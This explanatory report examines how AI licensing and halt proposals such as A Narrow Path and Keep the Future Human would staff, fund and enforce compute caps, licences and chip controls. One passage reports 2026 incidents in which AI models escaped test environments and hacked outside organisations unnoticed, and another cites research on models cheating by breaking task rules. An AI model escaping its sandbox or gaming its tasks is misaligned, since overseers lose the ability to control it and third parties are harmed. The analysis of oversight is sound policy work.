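# What AI licensing and halt proposals assume about the size, budget and expertise of regulators

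## What enforcement capacity is and how a plan can state it

AI licensing and halt proposals would put the development of the most powerful AI systems under government control. A licensing proposal would require a company to get official approval before training or selling such a system. A halt proposal would forbid development beyond a set point, usually by treaty, until certain conditions are met. Campaign groups, researchers and a few legislators have published such plans since 2023, most of them out of concern that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

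All of these plans create work, such as reading applications, visiting data centres, testing models, tracing chips and taking offenders to court. Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, expertise, legal powers and access that a body needs to make a rule effective. How fully a plan sets out that capacity is a separate question from whether its rule is good.

### Why the plans regulate computing power

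An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT begins as an enormous set of random numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers as the model processes huge amounts of text and other data. Developers run this arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. They count the arithmetic in FLOP, or single computer operations, and measure the speed of a chip or data centre in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

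*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI through this arithmetic, or "compute". It points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects. A cluster big enough to train a leading model fills a large data centre and uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can withhold chips, but an algorithm is very hard to withhold once people have it. Officials can count chips and operations. A few companies dominate key steps of chip production, such as design and printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

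For a regulator with few staff, the small number of companies is probably the most useful of these properties. Watching a handful of manufacturers takes fewer people than watching everyone who writes machine-learning code. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an obvious first step, which is a register of who owns the best chips. Nvidia would report who buys its chips, and Amazon's cloud business would report who rents them. But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that rules are less precise when they apply nearer the top of the supply chain, which runs from chip designers down to end users. A restriction on chips affects harmless customers as well as dangerous ones.

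Compute is also an imprecise measure of the harm a model could do, because it only roughly predicts capability, and capability only roughly predicts harm. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models could be dangerous despite using little compute, and that controls give companies a reason to look for ways round them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years. A regulator can lower its limit and supervise more developers, or keep the limit and miss some of the models it was set up to control.

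### Thresholds, licences and halts

A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP or FLOP/s above which a rule applies. A plan can set several, so that a developer must report a training run above the lowest, ask permission for one above the next, and not start one above the highest. Authors disagree widely about where to set them. Aguirre (2025) argues for hard caps on compute in *Keep the Future Human*, and in the essay's *Appendixes* he gives an example that requires registration of training runs above 10^25 FLOP and bans those above 10^27. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which Aguirre's registration requirement begins.

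A licensing regime forbids an activity unless a regulator has approved it. It is stricter than registration, which only requires a company to report what it is doing, and it applies earlier than liability law, under which a company pays after the harm. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) identifies three stages in making an advanced model at which a government could require a licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and releasing it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and its partner OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Each licence could carry conditions, such as protection against theft of the model or tests for dangerous abilities. In its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes a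 variant with licences for training, applications and large data centres.

A halt proposal forbids AI development beyond a set point until stated conditions are met. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including that researchers have a track record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Development below the set point continues in the meantime, and officials still have to check that it stays below.

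Licensing and halts make different demands on those officials. Licensing regulators spend much of their time reviewing applications that developers submit voluntarily, although they also face developers that hide. Inspectors enforcing a halt have to search for violators, which have strong reasons to hide, and Scher and colleagues count on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to help find them.

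### The parts of enforcement capacity

Headcount is the easiest part of enforcement capacity to state, but also the easiest to misread. The relevant figure is the number of people who do enforcement work, which may be a small fraction of a ministry's staff.

Those people also need technical expertise. Many plans rely on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whoever approves a safety case has to be able to find any flaws in it. Smith lists machine learning, cybersecurity and computer engineering among the skills that a US licensing body would need, and notes that machine-learning expertise sits mostly in industry and universities, while the federal government has too little. He thinks contractors could fill part of the gap at first, but the body would eventually need its own specialists.

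A regulator needs money for salaries and equipment. Smith would have the regulator build and test enforcement tools itself, which takes expensive computing power. The money may come from taxes or from a user fee, which regulated firms pay to fund their regulator.

Legal powers cover what a regulator may demand and what it may do to someone who refuses. For instance, under the licensing framework that US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced in 2023, the proposed oversight body could audit companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary *Oversight of AI*. Regulators also need access to sites and data, because a right to inspect is of little use if inspectors cannot find the building or understand what the machines inside are doing. Scher and colleagues want chips that can report their own use and resist tampering. Until engineers develop them, inspectors would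 need continuing physical access to the hardware.

The last part is the time a body needs before it can start work. It has to hire staff, write its rules and obtain its tools while the technology keeps changing, and Sastry and colleagues caution that some compute-based tools still depend on fundamental research. Legal scholars call law's lag behind technology the "pacing problem", and *Radical Optionality* describes it as worse for AI because even developers may not know at first what their systems can do. Smith suggests that speed may be the most important attribute of an AI regulator.

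A body can be strong in one of these parts and have nothing in another. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has specialists who test advanced models but no power to license or forbid those models. ControlAI wants governments to turn such institutes into regulators. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, disagrees, and argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that regulatory duties would threaten the AI Security Institute's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. If companies now give the AI Security Institute access to their models partly because it cannot punish them, legal powers could reduce that access, at least until the law required companies to grant it.

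### Four grades for what a plan contains

A plan can cover these needs in detail, in passing or not at all. Four grades describe the range. The sample clauses come from an invented law that sets up a Compute Inspectorate.

- Sized: the authors give a number for staff, inspections or money. "The Inspectorate shall employ at least 150 inspectors by the end of its second year."
- Source named: the authors identify where the people or the money would come from but give no number. "Licence fees shall cover the costs of the Inspectorate."
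- Deferred: the authors leave the estimate to a later body or date. "Within 180 days the Director shall report to Parliament on the staff that the Inspectorate needs."
- Unspecified: the authors give no number, no source and no later step for finding one. "The Inspectorate shall ensure that every licensee complies with this Act."

The grades record what a document contains, not whether it is right. A plan could specify 150 inspectors when it needs 1,500. Plans sometimes defer such details deliberately. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, does not contain the details of its inspections. Each country settled those separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections.

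The same plan can earn different grades for staff, money and expertise. Suppose the invented law set aside $40 million a year, required the Director to settle staff numbers later and left out qualifications. It would be sized for money, deferred for staff and unspecified for expertise. A reader could calculate that the budget would pay for 160 people at $250,000 each for salary and overheads. But that would be the reader's own estimate, and it wouldn't show how many of the 160 could judge a safety case. A plan can also name a source of expertise without giving a number. Smith, for example, does this when he mentions the US Department of Energy as a possible home for AI licensing because it could call on the specialists in its national laboratories.

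A sum of money named in a US bill may never be provided. The usual clause is an authorisation of appropriations, which permits Congress to fund a programme, but the money itself needs a separate appropriation that Congress may never pass. A bill with such a clause still counts as specifying a budget, because it gives a figure for what the work should cost.

### Capacity and political will

Political will is a government's readiness to adopt a rule and support it afterwards. Aguirre calls political and social will the "key missing ingredient" of his programme. Scher and colleagues concede that the will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they want a text ready for when it does. Critics often focus on political will too. A blogger, starship006 (2024), objected that the safety conditions in ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, would be costly and that the measures needed to meet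 them would probably be unpopular.

A government's capacity to enforce a rule is separate from its will to do so. It could pass a licensing law this month and find that it employs nobody able to assess the first application. It can also have capacity that it lacks the will to use. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report to the government. Smith expected the Commerce Department to run the scheme and noted that it already knew the chip trade from its work on export controls. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting rule but did not take away the department's knowledge of chips.

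A government with the political will can build enforcement capacity, up to a point, by raising salaries, borrowing experts from universities and passing emergency budgets. It is much less certain how quickly these measures would work when the regulated companies employ most of the experts.

### The main documents

Five documents contain most of the proposals. ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 and calls it its comprehensive policy proposal in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*. The shorter brief on a new regulator covers the licensing scheme. Aguirre's essay and the MIRI draft agreement are both from 2025. The oldest text is the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which the senators announced on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, lists licensing by an independent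 oversight body as the first of the framework's five pillars. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023.

Readers can fairly expect more detail about money and staff from a bill than from a treaty or an essay. Bills commonly contain clauses on both, while treaties often leave them to later negotiation and essays don't have to mention them.

| Document | Author | Date | Type | Body it would create or use |
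|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI | 2024 | Campaign plan | New national institutions, followed by international ones |
| *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* | ControlAI | Undated | Campaign brief | AI safety institutes, converted into national regulators |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | March 2025 | Essay | A US regulatory agency, then a new international agency modelled on the IAEA |
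| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | Draft treaty | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, with inspectors |
| Bipartisan framework for a US AI Act | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | September 2023 | Framework for a bill | A new independent oversight body |

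## Licences issued by a national regulator in A Narrow Path

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases, in October 2024. In Phase 0, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions meant to keep those controls in place when states compete or someone starts a rogue project. In Phase 2, scientists would learn how to measure intelligence and design powerful AI that people can control. The licensing scheme belongs to Phase 0, so national governments would have to run it before any international body existed to help them.

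ControlAI then turned the plan into proposals for individual countries. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its guide for campaigners, describes these as policies that governments can adopt immediately. The brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has one version for the United States, one for the United Kingdom and one for any country. The licences are nearly the same in all three, but the bodies that would issue them differ.

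### An application's route through the three licences

Suppose a company called Northlight wants to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It plans to rent 20,000 H100s from a cloud provider for about six weeks. A software firm will then build the model into a program that schedules operations in hospitals. Under A Narrow Path, each of the three businesses would need a different licence.

ControlAI would require a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, about the speed of 100 H100s. Northlight's cluster is 200 times over this limit, so the cloud provider needs a licence. A licensee must track its hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks, a practice borrowed from banking, to verify who its customers are before serving them. Training a large model at a site right at the limit would be very slow, since 100 H100s running at 40% of full speed would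 need almost eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP. ControlAI presumably set the limit low so that developers could not avoid scrutiny by spreading a training run over many small sites. It is unclear whether the limit applies to each building or to everything a provider owns, which would greatly affect the number of licensees.

Northlight itself needs a training licence, because its model is above 10^25 FLOP. In the UK brief, ControlAI asks applicants for detailed plans to reduce risk, matching the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The plans must include procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk. In the US version, ControlAI cites existing industrial safety and security boards as the inspiration for this licence, instead of referring to Seoul. In both countries ControlAI lets the regulator decide what makes a plan acceptable.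 It also sets no deadline for a decision, although a regulator with a year to decide could need far fewer reviewers than one with six weeks.

The review is harder because Northlight applies before the model exists, so officials have to assess a plan for controlling abilities that nobody has yet observed. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti discussed the current inability to predict AI capabilities precisely. If the developer cannot say exactly what its model will be able to do, a government reviewer can hardly do better from the paperwork. But ControlAI wants licensing to cover models before, during and after development, so there would be further checks after the first approval.

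The software firm needs an application licence to build its hospital program on Northlight's model. This licence also covers modifications to approved models, particularly those that make a model more capable. Approval is automatic if capability does not increase significantly. The US brief is stricter: it requires the firm to declare the program's purpose and sector, and it limits automatic approval to submissions that are also substantially similar to existing licences. The hospital program would still need any approvals that apply to its own sector. ControlAI explains that without an application licence, a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use of it.

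Automatic approval should spare expert staff from reviewing most applications, and the scheme probably could not work without it, as thousands of firms may build products on a single model. But someone has to decide whether an application involves a significant increase in capability. If the software firm decides, the regulator needs only clerical staff to file the firm's declaration and some way to catch false ones. If the regulator decides, it has to test the modified model, so approval is effectively no longer automatic. The briefs do not make clear which of these ControlAI intends.

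### Prohibitions that reach below the thresholds

The regulator would also enforce four prohibitions, even on models below the licensing thresholds. Developers may not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. They may not build or release a system without a robust safety case covering its "capabilities of concern". AI systems must not escape from their assigned environment, and must not improve or develop other AI systems.

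A regulator that only issues licences can wait for applications, but one that also enforces prohibitions would have to look for developers that have never contacted it and own too few chips to need a licence. The requirement for a safety case could create the most work. *The Direct Institutional Plan* contains a similar policy, under which companies would have to demonstrate, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Taken literally, that would require developers to write a safety case for every AI system, and the regulator to read them all. ControlAI describes its licensing system as one for advanced AI, so it may intend a narrower requirement. The regulator would then need a rule for deciding which small models are harmless enough to be exempt.

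The briefs word the prohibition on escape differently, which affects the regulator's work. In the UK and US versions, AI systems "must not escape" their environments. In the version for any country, ControlAI writes that they "must not be able to escape". A regulator could enforce the first wording after an incident. It would have to test a system's capabilities to enforce the second, and testers' failure to make the system escape would not prove that it never could. All three versions also let the regulator forbid access to outside networks that a developer has authorised, if it considers the access unsafe by design. Many ordinary AI products now search the web or operate other software, so officials would have to decide whether each one's access is unsafe.

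Events in 2026 suggest that the rule would be hard to police. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The disclosure prompted Anthropic, another leading developer, to review its own tests. It found that its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations, apparently because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner about the set-up. Anthropic had complete access to its own systems and still did not notice the breaches until that review. To find them, an outside regulator would have needed the same records and staff able to interpret them, or a law requiring the company to check.

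Readers of *A Narrow Path* have argued most about its prohibition on AI that improves AI. One commented on LessWrong that it would be too unpopular to implement, or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that the full policy applies only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation rather than by writing code, and that this leaves most harmless software alone. The reader then asked whether the definition covered ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since developers find the numbers inside those models by optimisation too. The definition does seem to cover them. The regulator would not have to examine ordinary software, but it would still have to ask how each AI developer uses AI tools in its own research.

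### Routine work and expert work

Much of the licensing work is clerical. Officials would register licensees, compare lists of chips with purchase records and check that cloud providers had verified their customers. They could also recognise when an application concerns a model the regulator has already licensed. People with experience in banking supervision or export controls could do most of this work after some training.

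Other tasks seem clerical but become harder if a company lies. Calculating the FLOP of a training run takes only multiplication if Northlight reports the run honestly, but if it divides the run into several and reports them separately, an engineer has to reconstruct what happened from the data centre's records. Customer checks are also limited, because they establish who rented the chips but not what the customer ran on them. None of the briefs mentions inspectors or site visits, although someone would have to confirm occasionally that the hardware in the building matches the hardware on the list.

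A regulator needs staff with experience of the most advanced models to judge a risk plan or safety case, measure whether capabilities have risen, and decide whether a system could escape. That work may get harder as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied what it calls cheating, where a model pursues something outside its task or breaks explicit rules, and Mondaq reports that its research suggests cheating could become harder to detect in more capable models. A regulator with enough testers for today's models might not have enough for the next ones.

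ControlAI would also create a board (the AI Security Board in the UK and US briefs, the AI Safety Board in the other) with the power to order the shutdown of a model or application in an emergency. Under the full plan, the cloud provider or the developer carries out the shutdown. A reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that a company would find this costly and might hesitate. The reader suggested that the regulator control the shutdown switch instead, and that companies be able to sue it for damages if it acted needlessly. The same reader thought this might be the eventual intention, once chips with built-in controls were widespread. A regulator that controlled the switch would depend less on companies' cooperation, but it would need technicians on call at all hours and a reserve to pay damages for needless shutdowns.

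### Staff, money and expertise in the briefs

All three briefs propose turning an existing institute into the regulator. ControlAI wants the US AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, to become an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce, renamed the AI Security Institute. Commissioners would lead it, much as they lead the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The President would nominate them for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and the seats would be split almost evenly between the parties. Experts would staff the AI Security Board, and a Scientific Advisory Group would draw on universities such as MIT, Harvard and Stanford.

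For the US agency, ControlAI says that Congress could leave the institute in Commerce, move it to a department such as Energy or Homeland Security, or create a coordinating body modelled on CFIUS, the committee of departments that reviews foreign investment for security risks. It advises against the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, because legal restrictions on their dealings with US persons would make it difficult to work with American AI companies. The choice affects capacity considerably, because a committee could borrow people from its member departments, while a new agency would have to hire its own lawyers, accountants and scientists.

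ControlAI suggests that the US regulator could charge user fees, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, and links to the FDA's fees for generic drugs. It argues that fees would align incentives and make the regulator act promptly. Fees would also mean that the agency didn't rely entirely on Congress for money each year. But many companies make generic drugs, while only a few train the largest AI models. An agency that charged per application would lose income whenever one of them postponed a model. It might also hesitate to refuse a licence to a company whose fees covered a large share of its salaries. An annual fee on all licensees, including data centres, would reduce both problems. Licensed companies or the government would still have to pay for the search for unlicensed companies.

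The UK brief makes no suggestion about fees. It would make the AI Security Institute an independent regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ControlAI says the government had already promised to change the institute from an advisory body to a statutory one. The brief again includes the advisory group, but names no universities. In the version for any country, ControlAI proposes the same conversion for the national institutes that governments agreed to build after the second AI summit in 2024. A country without an institute would have to create a regulator from scratch.

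None of the briefs contains a headcount or a budget. On the four grades, they come out as follows.

| Brief | Staff | Money | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Source named: the existing institute | Source named: possible user fees | Source named: the institute and leading universities |
| United Kingdom | Source named: the existing institute | Unspecified | Source named: the institute |
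| Any country | Source named: the national institute, where there is one | Unspecified | Source named: the national institute, where there is one |

The grades for staff are generous, because an institute's researchers could test models for the new regulator, but the briefs don't say where it would find the investigators and lawyers it would also need. A supporter of the campaign argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the AI Security Institute is well placed to regulate because of its technical expertise. That claim is reasonable for testing but weaker for the rest of a regulator's work, since the institute evaluates models only with the companies' consent, as a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, points out.

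ControlAI is much more specific about legal powers. Its brief for any country would let the regulator revoke the licences of a developer that breaks the prohibitions, delete the developer's AI systems and pursue it under criminal law. A regulator would probably use such severe powers rarely, but each use could mean years in court against a company with far more lawyers.

The grades in the table apply to the three briefs, not to *A Narrow Path* itself. Phase 1 of the plan includes an international research project called GUARD. One reader commented on *A Narrow Path* that GUARD could raise money as companies do, by selling shares and access to its models, and thought this might make the industry more willing to accept the plan. Raising money this way would also give GUARD, which is meant to make AI safe, a commercial reason to release more AI.

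### From briefs to a bill

ControlAI says it has since written draft bills for the UK and the US. The British one, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence and would establish "monitoring and control powers". The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons in September 2026.

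The briefs define superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The bill, according to Mondaq, instead defines it as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise or get round the human authorities responsible. Under the bill, the government would monitor and restrict "precursors", resources or inputs that someone could use to develop such a system. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* uses yet another definition, covering systems that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

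An official can check a training run against a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a calculator, but applying the bill's definition requires someone to judge in advance whether a system could defeat the British authorities. That takes people who understand advanced AI and people who know how the police, the armed forces and the electricity grid would respond. The definition is arguably closer to what ControlAI fears than any compute threshold, and it would not become outdated as algorithms improve. But the regulator would need the specialists who are hardest to recruit, whereas clerks could apply a compute threshold.

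The bill has little chance of becoming law in its present form. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbench MP rather than a minister, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The next debate is due on 13 November 2026 (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). When a private member's bill would add to public spending, only a minister can propose the resolution that authorises the money, so the bill's sponsor could not fund a regulator without the government's help.

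### Independent regulators in China

A national licensing scheme does little to prevent superintelligence if developers elsewhere carry on without one, and China is the hardest case after the United States. A Narrow Path relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of political decisions and can shut down training runs, prosecute individuals and even dissolve companies. In 2025 a critic red-teamed the plan, looking for ways it could fail under Chinese politics, and argued that such independence is unrealistic in a one-party state, where central government, local officials and favoured companies can all put pressure on a regulator. Small concessions, such as an under-reported training run or a rigged test, might accumulate until a company was close to superintelligence, with the regulator either unaware or complicit.

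The critic's best evidence comes from air pollution. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their industries. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. Officials could similarly protect a successful AI company by delaying inspections or filtering the information that reaches the capital. The example supports both the critic's complaint and the critic's remedy. The new inspectors still worked for the state, but they answered to someone who wanted the rule enforced, and they could see the evidence for themselves.

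The critic would require a national regulator to be competent and verifiable rather than independent. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where two national bodies work inside ministries led by the Communist Party and the IAEA carries out inspections alongside them. Foreign governments do not have to trust the Chinese regulator's motives if they can check its results. An international AI body could similarly observe local officials while supplying them with equipment and training.

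The comparison with nuclear power is limited because IAEA inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material, but no comparable instrument exists for checking a safety case. A company might also split a model into parts that each stay below the threshold and merge them later, as the critic also describes. Verification works best for the compute licence, where inspectors can count chips, and worst for the expert judgements on which the rest of the scheme depends. For those judgements, it still matters that the regulator is free to give an unwelcome answer.

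None of the three briefs mentions China, but in them ControlAI asks for less regulatory independence than the critic supposed. The British regulator would sit under a government department, and the American one could stay in Commerce, so a Chinese regulator inside a ministry would not depart completely from ControlAI's own designs. The critic's version would need more people, though. China would have to staff central teams to check on local officials as well as the regulator itself, and the international body would need its own inspectors who could assess advanced AI. The critic does not estimate how many people this would take.

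## Compute caps and chip controls in Keep the Future Human

ControlAI's licences need officials at almost every step, but in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre would leave much of that work to chips, developers and courts. He is a physics professor with ties to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, though the essay gives his own opinions. He wants governments to prevent both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, unsupervised, at least as well as top human experts. Superintelligence would be even more capable. Companies could still build "Tool AI", which is weaker, narrower or less autonomous and stays under human control.

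*Keep the Future Human* sets out its policy in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. Developers would report the compute they use, and governments would cap it. Developers of the riskiest systems would have to pay for any harm, and a regulator would license AI in tiers according to its abilities. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path* but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

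### The example implementation

In an example from the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, the US executive branch would start by citing national security and asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. According to Aguirre, no developer had trained a model that large by March 2025. The request would go to companies based in the US, doing business there or using chips made there. The government would urge other countries to follow and could lift the pause if they refused. It could make the request without inspectors, but someone would have to find out whether companies were complying, and the government would not yet have a register of large training runs to consult.

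Next, within "(say) one year", an executive order or an existing agency would make companies operating in the US register training runs above 10^25 FLOP in a federal database. Chip makers would have to meet requirements for their hardware and the software that drives it. Any cluster of linked chips capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would regularly need permission to keep computing. A remote "governor" would give that permission after receiving data on the cluster's activity. A "custodian" would report the total computation on its hardware to the agency. It is unclear whether the custodian is the data centre or the chip company, and the agency would receive far more reports if the custodian is the data centre.

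The example also limits a finished AI to running at 10^20 FLOP/s, to keep it from operating too quickly. The opening request covers only training, so this limit would presumably start with a later rule. Aguirre measures the speed by dividing the operations behind an AI's next output by the time between outputs. He applies the limit to a system of connected neural networks, but a large data centre may run thousands of copies of a model, so officials would have to decide when copies that exchange messages count as one system.

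Counting the training compute takes judgement too. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and uses its output to train a second model with another 5 × 10^26. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, the second model's total is 1.1 × 10^27, which is over the cap, although neither run exceeds it alone. An auditor would have to trace where the training data came from. The count excludes earlier computation once a person has made a "significant change" to the data, and someone has to decide what is significant. At first, developers would submit good-faith estimates of their compute every quarter, along with estimates of energy use and cost. Later, they would submit cryptographic proof. The energy figures could help officials catch a developer that under-reports its compute, but the agency would need staff to compare the two.

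Keep the Future Human sets no dates for the international steps. The US, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the IAEA. Members would impose rules on their chip makers at least as strict as the American ones and restrict exports of the best hardware to countries outside the agreement. The hardware would eventually send its usage data directly to the international agency as well. The agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe. The agency would need researchers to measure how fast algorithms were improving.

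### What chip controls leave for officials

Aguirre wants the hardware to carry out most routine checks. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages, and a governor could estimate the chip's location by timing its replies. The governor could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips connect to each other, or cap how fast a model runs. It could license computation in small amounts and turn a model off by withholding the next license. Chips could also produce proof of the code, data and compute used for a model.

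The plan assumes that existing chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls, and that manufacturers can add many of the requirements through software updates. It also assumes that the governor needs only usage data, not access to the models, and that a few large companies can verify compliance.

By default, the governor would be the company that sells the chips, although Aguirre allows for other arrangements, including several governors who must agree. Employees of a company such as Nvidia, rather than civil servants, would then do much of the daily work. Aguirre notes that AI hardware is a fairly small part of most suppliers' business, but not Nvidia's. To enforce the limits, Nvidia would have to cut off its own customers, so the regulator would need staff who could audit its decisions.

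Officials would also have to write the rules. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, is an example of the work involved. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to consult the public and other departments and write a final rule. Commerce would have to explain how the rule applies in countries with strict data and privacy laws. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would also require Commerce and the Defense Department to study further controls, such as protection against tampering. Aguirre's plan covers more functions and would also apply to chips inside the US.

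Once the rules were in force, inspectors would have to confirm that the updates had reached the chips and that nobody had moved the hardware. A drug company whose cluster stopped because of a faulty location reading would want to appeal, probably within hours. An earlier draft from the House Rules Committee would make licensed exporters tell Commerce when they have credible information that a chip is not where it should be, and officials would then have to investigate whether a smuggler has it. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could also request information from companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips but don't need a licence. CBO (2026), the office that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects those companies to have the information readily available and to spend less than $214 million a year complying. Commerce would still need people to decide what to request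 and to act on the answers.

### Liability and the courts

Aguirre doubts that regulation will come quickly enough, so he would also make companies strictly liable for harm, which means they would pay for damage even if nobody could show that they were careless. This would apply to AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable, and would cover every company responsible for the system. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He hopes that companies would then decide not to build AGI until they could control it.

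A developer could return to ordinary liability by claiming a "safe harbour", for instance because its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. For a small model, credible estimates would be enough if they put its compute below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running it. For a claim on other grounds, the developer would write a safety case, which an agency or an auditor with credentials from one would have to approve.

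Developers would write the safety cases, but reviewing them takes the same expertise as under a licensing scheme. If private auditors review them, the agency has to examine the auditors, remove careless ones and hear appeals from developers they turn down. Aguirre wants groups of companies to work with non-profits and government agencies to define terms such as "narrow". Officials would need to know enough to notice a definition that mainly suits the companies.

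Liability would also replace officials only temporarily. As regulations take effect, complying with them would become the safe harbour from liability, and Aguirre concludes that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm. The regulator would then have to do most of the work that liability had allowed it to postpone.

Courts would hear claims for damages, and judges could order a company to stop a dangerous training run. Aguirre wants legislation to set out when judges may issue such orders, but he doesn't say who could request them. Outsiders rarely know what a company is training, so the requests would usually have to come from government lawyers, with evidence from independent investigators and experts. He also warns that ordinary lawsuits would take years and end in fines too small to matter to the largest developers. He supports personal liability partly for this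 reason, but criminal cases against executives would also need prosecutors.

### The evidence in each tier

Aguirre eventually wants a regulator that sorts AI into five risk tiers. The first four depend on how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are strong in a system, and the fifth depends on compute.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
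| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, and independent safety audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, with evidence on cybersecurity, control, a permanent off-switch, human values and misuse |
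| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Staff could identify an RT-4 system from its compute alone, but the other tiers require them to judge what a system can do. A system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it perform long tasks without much supervision, so testers would have to try to make it do this. Aguirre classes GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. Companies now sell models as agents that complete long tasks by themselves, and many of those would probably fall into RT-3. Aguirre doesn't specify in the appendixes whether the developer or the regulator assigns the tier.

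In RT-2, auditors would attack the system to find weaknesses, both with and without access to its inner workings. The regulator would have to judge whether they had tried hard enough. National authorities would approve the safety case "wherever the model can be used". If a company released a model in 50 countries, 50 regulators would need people able to assess the same document. Aguirre mentions that international agencies might review safety cases, which would let smaller countries share experts.

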